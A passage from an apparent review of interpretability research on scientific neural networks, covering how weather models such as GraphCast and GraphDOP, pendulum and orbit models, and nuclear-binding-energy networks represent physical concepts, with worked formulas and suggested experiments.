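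Gichoya and colleagues trained the networks to predict race, so the high scores show that the images contain information about race. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a network trained only to detect disease represents race and uses it. If such a network had a direction for race that changed its diagnoses, the direction would pass the test of use but still fail the test of naming.

Part of the explanation later turned out to be technical. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, studied two large X-ray collections and found that the way staff take and process the images influences the predictions, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. People can understand this instrument artefact once they know where to look. Lotter also found that correcting for these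 differences, without using any information about race, reduced a known bias in diagnosis. The technical settings don't explain everything, and there is still no agreed description of the rest of the signal.

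## Do weather models trained on observations differ inside from those trained on reanalysis?

Weather forecasting is better suited than X-ray reading to studying the effects of curated input, because the networks that read X-rays all start from images. Some weather networks learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that people made with the help of a physical model, and others learn directly from measurements. Researchers have looked for physical concepts in both kinds of network, but so far with different tools.

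### How a reanalysis is made

To make a reanalysis, a forecasting centre runs a physical model of the atmosphere through past decades and keeps correcting it with observations. At each step, the model produces a background forecast of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure across a grid. A program called an observation operator calculates what each instrument would have recorded if this forecast were right. The centre then corrects the forecast:

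analysis = background + K × (actual reading − expected reading).

The weight K depends on how much the centre trusts each source. Suppose the background temperature at a station is 10 °C with an error variance of 4, and the thermometer reads 12 °C with an error variance of 1. Then K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the corrected temperature is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 °C. In practice K is a huge matrix that also spreads each correction to nearby points and other variables, so a pressure reading from one ship changes the estimated winds around it.

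A network trained on a reanalysis is given physicists' variables and doesn't have to derive them itself. A satellite's microwave sounder records radiation that depends on temperature and humidity throughout a deep layer of air, but a reanalysis lists temperature and humidity separately at each level.

According to *Earth-o1* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), systems that force observations onto a fixed grid thin out or discard more than 90% of the available satellite information. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that networks trained on a reanalysis take on the errors of the physical model used to produce it.

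### Inside a model trained on reanalysis

GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, learned from about 40 years of the ERA5 reanalysis. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Internally, it has 512 activations at each of 40,962 mesh points around the globe and updates them through 16 layers.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the eighth layer. Their main dictionary has 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point. They collected 2.39 billion activation vectors, nearly five times as many as in the largest run that Ghosh and colleagues used to study how data affects dictionaries. A shortage of data is therefore less worrying here than in most scientific studies.

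#### A feature for tropical cyclones

They scored each feature by how well it marks the mesh points that people had labelled as part of a tropical cyclone. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of marked points that really are in a cyclone) with recall (the share of cyclone points that the feature marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If cyclones cover 25 points and a feature marks 20 points, 10 of them correctly, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, while the best of the 512 individual neurons had an F1 of 0.01. The feature fired in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

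That contrast exaggerates how little information about cyclones the neurons contain. Ordinary points outnumber cyclone points by about 10,000 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms makes the F1 score very low. A detector that marked 90% of cyclone points and only 1% of the others would have an F1 of about 0.02. A sparse feature avoids most false alarms because it is zero almost everywhere. The feature is far more specific than any neuron, but a neuron with a score of 0.01 could still carry useful information about cyclones.

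The gap was also much smaller for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to places like California. The best neuron scored 0.30, which beat one of the autoencoders MacMillan and Ouellette tried. No feature in any dictionary scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a stalled pressure pattern obstructs the usual westerly flow. GraphCast may represent blocking through several features, or may not represent it as a unit at all.

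#### Ice, deserts and the mesh

Many of GraphCast's features follow daily or yearly cycles. Some respond to heating in deserts, and one tracks the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two others rise and fall with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice.

MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. A feature for very cold air over polar seas would follow much the same yearly cycle. Ice also affects the temperatures in the reanalysis, which would make it easier to infer. Course slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces ERA5, describe a similar case in which a network that forecasts ocean waves learned where the ice is from the low waves beneath it. The slides attribute this to the datasets being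 coupled, even though the models may not be.

A few features track the structure of GraphCast's mesh. Its designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid, and points from the early divisions have longer-range connections than the rest. These features fire mainly at such points, whatever the weather. They resemble instrument artefacts, but the pattern comes from the network's architecture.

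As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the data have them, so these cycles alone aren't evidence that a model has learned anything. The most active features of the random copy mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained model looked more like weather. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and a cyclone score for the random copy would have been more informative.

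#### Making a hurricane stronger

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its value by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Raising the feature strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and reducing it did the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Only the largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm.

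They then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the pull of the pressure gradient should roughly balance the forces that come from the curved motion of the air and the rotation of the Earth:

g × slope = v²/r + f v.

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye, f depends on latitude, and the slope is how steeply a surface of constant pressure rises away from the eye. At 50 km from the eye and 28° north, a wind of 50 metres a second requires a slope of about 5.4 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 60 requires about 7.8. Raising the wind without steepening the pressure surface would break the balance. The balance held well for moderate changes to the feature.

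The cyclone feature therefore passes the test of use better than almost any other feature in a scientific model, but MacMillan and Ouellette don't report what happens when they change unrelated features by the same amount. They also note that later layers may repair an unphysical change. The balance is also weak evidence that GraphCast discovered physics from measurements, because its training data already contained such balances. The physical model behind ERA5 enforces or closely follows them.

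#### Five dictionaries for the same storms

The original study used one dictionary for its cyclone feature, which is risky because features vary with the random seed. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and tested them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At the eighth layer, every dictionary had a feature that tracked cyclone positions, but the typical F1 of the best feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. Depending on the seed, a researcher might report one clear cyclone feature or two rival candidates.

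Liu and colleagues also asked how many features share the information about a storm's position, intensity and pressure pattern. They gave each feature a score for each property, worked out its share pᵢ of the total, and calculated an effective number of features:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

Two features with equal shares give an effective number (N) of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. In the main dictionary, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The features that matched position and those that matched the pressure pattern had an effective overlap of about four features. GraphCast's "cyclone feature" is therefore the most prominent member of a group. Some of the overlap must come from the weather, because a cyclone is by definition an area of low pressure.

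The match also changed with depth, and from the eighth layer onwards the leading features fitted the cyclone's position six hours later better than its present position. This makes sense in a network that turns the present state into a forecast, and it gives an expert a rough idea of where the network forms its prediction. Liu and colleagues did no steering, so their results show that the features match the cyclone's position but not that the network uses them.

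Simpler methods also find interpretable directions in GraphCast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026) applied PCA to activations from a region containing a low-pressure trough. The main direction showed a pair of opposite signals around other troughs in the northern mid-latitudes. Another direction, fitted over the edge of the Sahara, matched humidity across much of the tropics. Several of the 512 activations contributed to both directions, so each would be hard to label on its own. These are preliminary case studies, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

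### Models that learn from observations

GraphDOP, a research model from ECMWF, is trained without reanalysis. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts the observations of the next 12 hours. A separate encoder for each type of instrument maps its readings onto a shared grid of about 40,000 points, with 1,024 activations at each point. A transformer moves this internal state forward in time, and separate decoders turn it into predicted readings.

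Many of the observations, however, are already in human terms. Weather stations report pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, and weather balloons report temperature and wind at standard pressure levels, whereas a microwave sounder gives brightness in various channels. GraphDOP has to predict these weather quantities as well as the satellite readings, which favours an internal state from which the weather quantities are easy to compute. The same complication applies to other observation-trained models to different degrees.

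| Model | Instrument readings it learns to predict | Named physical quantities it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| GraphDOP | Microwave, infrared and visible channels | Pressure, temperature, humidity, wind |
| OCELOT | Microwave, infrared and visible channels, radar backscatter | Pressure, temperature, dew point, wind |
| Earth-o1 | Calibrated readings from 13 satellite sources | Measurements from surface and other local networks |
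| ObsCast | None | Temperature, humidity, dew point, wind speed, rain |

A weather model trained only on observations can still have targets as human-curated as those of a model trained on reanalysis. ObsCast, which Zhao and colleagues built at Microsoft for regional forecasts, uses no data from a physical model. But its first stage learns to reproduce station measurements and fills in a map of them, and its second stage learns to predict those maps.

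#### One cloud, three instruments

In *Learning from Nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) compared GraphDOP's predictions for different instruments, looking for signs that the model has a single internal picture of the weather. Its forecasts of the cloud cover that weather stations would report matched its forecasts of infrared and visible satellite images, even over the South Pacific, where stations rarely report clouds. It also predicted how clouds would look in visible light in places that had been dark during the 12 hours of input, so it must have used other sensors to locate them.

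GraphDOP separates some effects of the instrument from the weather. A sounder that scans sideways measures through more air at the edge of its track than straight down, which can change a reading by about 10 kelvins. GraphDOP receives the viewing angle as an input and reproduces this effect closely. When Lean and colleagues set every angle to zero, the stripes vanished from the predicted map and the air masses became visible. Sunlight reflected from the sea correctly brightened the predicted visible-light images without appearing as cloud in the station-style forecast.

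In another experiment, they trained a version whose only inputs were infrared images from satellites above the Atlantic side of the globe. It placed a storm south of Iceland quite accurately and estimated the pressure at its centre, which infrared sensors can't measure directly. Outside the satellites' view, the forecast drifted towards average seasonal conditions. But the training targets included pressure and wind readings from around the world, so people had chosen which hidden quantities the network learned to infer.

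#### Sea ice again

*Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) takes a version of GraphDOP that uses more instruments and tests it on events that involve the ocean, ice or land. One was the rapid freezing of the sea off Siberia in October 2022. A ten-day forecast captured the overall growth of the ice, although the model's training data had no ice labels. The forecast had too much or too little ice in several seas, mostly where its winds were also wrong.

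GraphDOP had an easier task than GraphCast here because it learns to predict microwave readings in which ice stands out clearly from open water. Ice emits more radiation than water at those wavelengths. The evidence for the two models also differs. MacMillan and Ouellette found internal features that follow the ice but did not test whether they affect the forecast. Boucher and colleagues showed that the ice was forecast well, without looking for the internal features behind the forecast.

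Two other cases suggest that the parts of a GraphDOP forecast are consistent with each other. After Hurricane Ian, GraphDOP predicted a strip of cooler water along the storm's track that was sharper than in ERA5 and closer to a satellite-based product. ERA5 uses daily averages of sea temperature, which lag behind such rapid changes, so a network trained on observations could learn detail that curation had removed. During the European heatwave of July 2022, GraphDOP predicted air that was too cool and soil that was too wet over Britain. These errors are consistent because moist soil warms the air less. Slides from ECMWF also compare GraphDOP's high-altitude winds with the winds implied by its own predicted pressure pattern, as a further check.

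All these tests examine GraphDOP's outputs. They show that its internal state contains a lot of consistent information about the weather, but not whether a single direction in that state represents cloud, ice or a cyclone.

### Tracing a forecast back to the observations

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, examined how the model's forecasts depend on its inputs. They calculated how much a forecast quantity y, such as the pressure over Ireland, changes when an input reading xⱼ changes slightly:

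sensitivity = ∂y/∂xⱼ.

Deep-learning software can do this by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network. Suppose h = 2x₁ + x₂ and y = 3h². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h is 2. The program finds ∂y/∂h = 6h = 12, then multiplies this by ∂h/∂x₁ = 2 for x₁ and by ∂h/∂x₂ = 1 for x₂, which gives sensitivities of 24 and 12. A single backward pass gives the sensitivity of y to every input, even when there are millions. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Here the researchers kept the weights fixed and continued the calculation back to the inputs.

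Meteorologists have used the same mathematics for decades in adjoint models, which trace a change in the forecast back through the linearised equations of a physical weather model to the initial conditions. ECMWF's main assimilation method depends on an adjoint model. Programmers have to write and maintain the adjoint of a physical model as extra code, but neural network software provides it automatically.

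#### Kerguelen and Ireland

Kerguelen is a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean with a weather station. Laloyaux and colleagues calculated how a 12-hour forecast of the island's air temperature depended on one microwave channel at three points in training. After 1,500 training steps, the sensitivities were small. After 50,000 steps, they formed a clear pattern and were largest to the west of the island. The winds there blow from the west, so the model had learned to rely on the air moving toward the island.

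The other case was a storm that began as Hurricane Martin and hit Ireland on 8 November 2022. The forecasts were most sensitive to the areas where a meteorologist would look. In the one-day forecast, the predicted pressure over Ireland depended most on water-vapour readings just to the west, where the storm was. In the two- and three-day forecasts, the sensitive area was farther west, around the low-pressure systems then crossing the Atlantic.

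These maps make it less likely that GraphDOP relies on irrelevant inputs. But any accurate forecast of a storm must depend on where the storm came from, so the maps are little evidence of how the network represents the storm. Laloyaux and colleagues compare the mechanism to the way physical equations carry moisture along with the wind, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

#### Which observations help?

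A sensitivity measures influence, which can make a forecast better or worse. To tell these apart, Laloyaux and colleagues borrowed a measure called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact. Let F be the forecast of one quantity, r its true value, xⱼ an observation and bⱼ the value that an earlier forecast had predicted for that observation. Then

impact = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × [F′(b)(F(b) − r) + F′(x)(F(x) − r)],

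where F′ is the sensitivity to observation j. In a one-observation example, let F(x) = 0.5x, with b = 6, x = 7 and r = 4. The forecast from the predicted value is 3, and the forecast from the real observation is 3.5, so the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25. The formula gives 1 × [0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5)] = −0.75, which is exactly the change. For a nonlinear network the result is an approximation.

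In the first months of 2023, most types of data reduced the error of 12-hour forecasts. The most helpful microwave channels included one that responds mainly to the surface and one that responds to humidity. Two channels that mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere made the forecasts slightly worse on average. The researchers suggest that such mixtures are harder for GraphDOP to interpret. Pressure readings from remote oceans helped more than readings from Europe and the United States, where stations are plentiful. Physical forecasting systems behave similarly.

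To forecast what a weather balloon would measure, GraphDOP relied mainly on earlier balloon measurements of the same quantity at the same height. Microwave channels became more important when the forecast extended from 12 to 36 hours. The shift was stronger around Antarctica. For temperatures about 1.5 km up at coastal stations there, balloon temperature readings accounted for about 3% of the error reduction one day ahead and almost none four days ahead, while the contribution of one infrared channel grew from 2% to 3%.

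GraphDOP's short-range forecasts rely heavily on inputs already expressed in human terms, while its longer forecasts rely more on radiances. If raw data lead to less legible concepts, researchers should look for them in the processing behind the longer forecasts.

### What the two bodies of evidence can be compared on

GraphCast and GraphDOP both look physically sensible, but the evidence for each answers a different question.

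| Test of legibility | GraphCast (reanalysis) | GraphDOP (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Cyclones, atmospheric rivers, humidity | Cloud, pressure and wind, through decoders trained with the model |
| Single direction | Yes for cyclones, no for blocking | Not tested |
| Naming | Cyclone feature checked against labels | Not tested |
| Use | Steering changes storms as expected | Sensitivities show which inputs matter, not which internal directions |

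Sensitivities can't fill the gaps in the right-hand column. If one layer's activations were rotated and the next layer undid the rotation, every forecast and sensitivity map would stay the same, no matter how hard the directions in the rotated layer became to interpret. The maps are easy to read because they use the coordinates of the inputs, which people chose.

The networks also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of their training data. GraphCast has 512 activations per point, uses message passing between mesh points and predicts six hours ahead. GraphDOP has 1,024 activations, uses a transformer and predicts 12 hours of readings. Their accuracy differs too. Boucher and colleagues found that GraphDOP badly underestimated the strength of Hurricane Ian, possibly because few buoys or stations record the pressure inside a storm. If such a model lacked a cyclone feature, the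 cause might be poor data on cyclones rather than a different way of representing them.

No published study appears to apply the same method for finding internal features to both kinds of weather model. The closest results come from two decoding studies that tested for different concepts. *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, by Richards and Balan, found that the activations of Microsoft's Aurora model clearly separate land from sea. Gong and colleagues trained small decoders to extract sea ice and carbon monoxide from the internal state of Earth-o1, which learned by reconstructing observations hidden from it.

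### One network, three sets of targets

OCELOT would be a good starting point for a proper experiment. Its code is public, and its mesh has the same 40,962 points as GraphCast's. Gholoubi and colleagues plan to calculate the impact of its observations, as Laloyaux and colleagues did for GraphDOP, but they have not reported on its internal features. Its forecasts are good enough to make it worth studying. Twelve hours ahead, its typical error in surface temperature was 3.64 kelvins, compared with 2.83 for the main US physical model and 6.66 for a forecast that assumes no change.

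A team could train three versions of this network that all receive only satellite readings as input. The infrared experiment by Lean and colleagues suggests that such readings are enough to infer much about the weather.

| Version | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|
| A | Temperature, wind, humidity and pressure from ERA5 |
| B | The same quantities as measured by stations and balloons |
| C | Later satellite readings only |

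Comparing A with B would show the effect of the reanalysis, including its physical model and its complete coverage. Comparing B with C would show the effect of training a model to predict human-chosen variables, which nobody has tested in these models. Measuring the effect of curated inputs would require a fourth version with ERA5 as both input and target. The computing requirements look manageable, since Laloyaux and colleagues trained a reduced GraphDOP on four graphics processors and OCELOT needed eight.

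The team would then train several sparse autoencoders on each version and on untrained copies. They would need labels that don't favour one version. Sea ice records come largely from microwave satellites, so they would favour version C, while labels for atmospheric rivers often rely on moisture fields from a reanalysis and would favour version A. Cyclone tracks compiled by forecasters are more neutral. To test whether each version uses its best cyclone feature, the team could strengthen that feature and see how the predictions change. Version C doesn't predict wind, so they would have to judge the change from its predicted satellite readings or train a wind decoder on the frozen network.

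The team could use the same networks to test whether a model distinguishes a faulty sensor from a warmer atmosphere. They would add a slowly growing error to one satellite's readings in the training data, then search each version for a direction that follows the error and not the true temperature. Representing the drift would reduce version C's training error, because C must predict the faulty readings, whereas version A's would fall only if it removed the drift. Lean and colleagues leave open whether GraphDOP can correct such errors by itself. If C had a clear direction for the drift and A did not, training on raw data would have made at least one important concept easier to find.

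## Do models of motion and matter recover the variables physicists use?

Physicists know the few variables that determine what a pendulum or an orbiting planet does next, so they can list the concepts a good model of either should contain, whereas nobody has a complete list for weather models. Researchers have used systems with known variables to test networks whose inputs range from raw video to velocity and pressure on a grid.

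### Pendulums on video

A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, but four numbers, called state variables, describe it completely at any moment: the angle of each rod and how fast each angle is changing. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues asked whether a program could work out from video alone how many state variables a system has and what they might be. They collected videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame.

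Each frame contained 49,152 numbers. A network learned to predict the next two frames from two consecutive ones, passing the information through a layer with far fewer numbers, though still many more than four. If four state variables are enough to describe the system, the layer's activations should lie on a curved four-dimensional surface inside the larger space.

One can measure the dimension of a surface by how quickly neighbours accumulate. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours. On a plane it takes in four times as many, and in four dimensions 2⁴ = 16 times as many. The estimator that Chen and colleagues used applies this idea to the distances T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

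dimension ≈ (k − 2) / Σ log(Tₖ / Tⱼ),

where the sum runs over the k − 1 nearer ones. In a high-dimensional space, most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. The program averages over many points.

According to Columbia Engineering, Chen and colleagues' method gave an estimate of 4.7 state variables for the double pendulum. They rounded this to 4, the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. The rounding rule relies on knowledge of mechanics, and it can hide a large error. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), the same method gave 3.52 for the double pendulum and 4.46 for an elastic pendulum. The second estimate would round to 4, although the system has six state variables. The paper's new method gave 4.02 for the double pendulum and 6.00 for the elastic pendulum.

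#### Four numbers, but which four?

Chen and colleagues then trained a second network to compress the activations into the estimated number of variables. For the double pendulum, none of the four resulting variables obviously matched an angle or a velocity. The rotation argument gives no reason to expect a match, since any reversible mixture of the four, even a nonlinear one, would predict the video equally well. ScienceAlert quotes Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, as saying that each time the program restarted, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

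To look for familiar quantities in the four numbers, the researchers trained another network to convert them into physical variables, using labels for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees a second for the two velocities. Converting from the first four PCA directions of the original activations gave much larger errors for the angles, 29 and 46 degrees. The four numbers therefore contain roughly the right information, but extracting it required labels and a nonlinear network.

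Later researchers got more interpretable variables from the same kind of video by training models to produce variables that change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* shows that the original method's variables jump suddenly even when the pendulum swings smoothly, while the new method's variables change continuously. For a single pendulum, one of the new variables falls as the angle rises. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise describes the learned state space as "highly disorganized" without such constraints. Since the videos stayed the same, the variables became easier to interpret because the training objective changed.

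#### Energy without labels

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked for one quantity instead of a full set. He trained DreamerV3, a published network that learns to predict what it will observe next, on simulated video of a frictionless pendulum. The energy of such a pendulum stays constant during a recording but differs between recordings. Bao therefore searched through polynomials of the network's activations for one with a small value of

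ratio = average variance within a recording / total variance.

The angle would score near 1, since it varies about as much within one recording as across all of them. Energy would score near 0. The search used no labels, and Bao compared the result with the true energy only afterwards.

| Networks | Correlation with true energy |
|---|---|
| Three trained on a frictionless pendulum | 0.967–0.975 |
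| Six untrained | 0.170–0.908 |
| Three trained on a damped pendulum | 0.018–0.090 |

The search failed on a damped pendulum, as it should, because that pendulum loses energy and has no such conserved quantity. The results from untrained networks are more troubling, because a random network can preserve enough information about angle and speed for a flexible search to reconstruct energy from it. Even a correlation of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of learning. Training mainly made the result consistent from one network to the next.

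Bao also tested whether the energy-like quantity matters to the network's predictions. When DreamerV3 predicts many frames ahead without seeing new ones, this quantity drifts. Adjusting the activations at every step to move it back towards its starting value reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9–3.5%, while doing the same with random polynomials of the same size typically raised the error by 54%. On one of the three networks, however, 3 of 20 random polynomials reduced the error more than the energy-like quantity did.

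This is good evidence that a network can learn a textbook quantity from pixels, though the quantity is a polynomial in 12 directions rather than a single direction. Bao also had to search specifically for something conserved, and conservation is an idea from physics.

### Orbits as coordinates

A list of a planet's coordinates is more curated than a video of the planet, because someone has already decided that its position matters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of the positions of a sun and its planets. The transformer predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999.

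Kepler could predict orbits without any notion of force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had gone further and learned Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

#### The inductive bias probe

In the inductive bias probe, researchers teach a trained network a new task from a few examples and observe how it generalises to new cases, without examining its activations. If what the network has learned is organised around certain variables, it should generalise in terms of those variables.

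They also applied the probe to a simpler system, a marker that moves left and right along a row of five positions. From the first position, "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second. The researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small set of move sequences with their labels, and had it label new sequences. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. A network that represents the marker's position should nearly always give those two sequences the same label and often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions.

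A transformer trained to predict moves always gave a legal move as its top prediction, but it scored 0.483 for treating identical positions alike and 0.677 for telling different ones apart, on a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.268 and 0.742 on the same measures.

For orbits, the labels were simple functions of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a small model that received these quantities directly. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states, and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

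They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Given 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force's strength in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the law implied by its predictions. This method found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's. It recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

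The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair, because the oracle received the masses. A light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so no network could work out that mass from the positions. This may explain some of the nonsense in the five laws, but it doesn't explain the poor force vectors, which the researchers had rescaled within each orbit so that the mass cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and still got an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

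#### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word with its own random starting vector, so neighbouring bins began training no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trained vectors and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. A network can't accurately calculate distances, let alone an inverse-square force, from coordinates this imprecise.

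They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then predicted orbits better, but force became precisely decodable only when they also cut the number of past positions it could see from 100 to 2. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

If a coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10 in a time step of Δt = 0.2, the next value without any force would be 1.20. If it is actually 1.18, dividing the difference of −0.02 by Δt² = 0.04 gives an acceleration of −0.5. A network given only two positions has to supply this acceleration, which is the force per unit mass, to predict the next position. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

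| Past positions available | Probe R² for force | Probe R² for the ellipse's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory made more accurate forecasts, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's variables over Newton's. People can interpret both sets of variables. Both networks learned from the same orbits, and the length of their memory determined which theory they came to resemble.

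This experiment was easier than the original because it had a single sun of fixed mass at the centre, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. An untrained network would be a useful control, as it was for Bao. The probes could also have missed a third description of an orbit that nobody looked for.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and changed other parts of the training. In one version, they recorded each planet's position relative to its star and also trained the network to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine between the predicted and true force directions, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees, so the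 network was still far from recovering Newton's force. The result also comes from only one pretraining run of each version.

The most accurate forecasts came from a different version, which added a component that computes interactions between pairs of bodies. Adding it to the network with relative coordinates cut the squared position error from 0.203 to 0.063 (in squared Earth–Sun distances). But angular momentum, which a real orbit conserves, drifted more, with its score rising from 0.45 to 0.61. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model has recovered the variables physicists use.

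### Nuclei: measurements or a formula

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks to predict the properties of atomic nuclei from two whole numbers, the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N. Few inputs are more heavily curated by humans. The most important property was the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Some networks learned from a table of measurements supplemented with estimates, and others from values computed with a standard formula. Because the inputs were the same, this is one of the few comparisons that come close to isolating the effect of putting human theory into the training targets.

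The formula treats a nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = Z + N, it is

E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing.

The first term grows with the drop's volume. The next three subtract energy for particles at the surface, repulsion between protons, and unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term raises the energy when Z and N are both even and lowers it when both are odd.

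#### The helix

The networks store a long vector for each possible value of Z and N. When Kitouni and colleagues plotted these vectors along their first three PCA directions, the numbers lined up in order along a helix. The helix appeared with both kinds of training target but was cleaner when the targets came from the formula.

The helix makes physical sense. Moving along its axis raises the predicted energy, much as the volume term does. Moving around it lets the network represent that each N has a best Z and that the energy per particle falls off on either side. To test this, the researchers altered the helix and ran the rest of the network as usual. Stretching the helix shifted all the predictions up, and widening it made the fall-off steeper, as a larger fourth term would. The helix therefore passes a fairly demanding version of the test of use.

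The helix also depended on how the network was trained. It appeared only when binding energy was among the targets, and it disappeared when the researchers turned off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the network predicted new nuclei about as well and still arranged the numbers along a continuous curve, but not a helix. Several arrangements work, and weight decay helped select the one that physicists found interesting.

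#### A staircase that the formula lacks

Kitouni and colleagues also compared PCA directions in the last hidden layer with known terms from nuclear theory. In networks trained on measurements, the leading direction resembled the volume term, and another separated even from odd numbers, as the pairing term does. A third had a staircase pattern that isn't in the formula but resembled a correction from the nuclear shell model. That model explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28 and 50, are unusually stable.

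A network trained only on the formula's output would have had no data from which to learn the staircase. Training on measurements therefore added a concept, which researchers could identify only because physicists had developed the shell model decades earlier. The researchers also picked the most similar pairs from many directions and many terms, which made close matches easier to find.

Kitouni and colleagues then used symbolic regression to turn the network's directions into a new formula for binding energy. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, against 8,000 keV for the standard liquid-drop formula, but they concede that the new formula is harder to interpret. It includes sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z), which doesn't correspond to any term in the liquid-drop formula.

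Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this sort of rediscovery, and the nuclear results fit it reasonably well. But they are an easy test, because people had already chosen the two variables that everything depends on.

### Fluids: one quantity and 22,528 features

Walrus is a foundation model with 1.3 billion parameters that predicts how fluids and similar materials move. It learned from simulations of 19 kinds of physical system. For the flows discussed here, it receives velocity, pressure and the concentration of a tracer (a substance carried by the fluid, like dye) on a grid, and predicts their values a moment later. Physicists defined all of these variables, and the simulator computed them from known equations. Walrus is therefore a good test of whether curated inputs and targets are enough to make a network easy to interpret.

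Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on the middle of Walrus's 40 blocks. They studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl up into vortices. To find features worth examining, they compared each one with enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirling in a flow. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical velocities, the local spin of the fluid, called vorticity, is

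ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y,

and enstrophy is the integral of ω² over the whole area. A patch of area 2 with a vorticity of 3 contributes 2 × 3² = 18, and a patch spinning equally fast the other way contributes the same.

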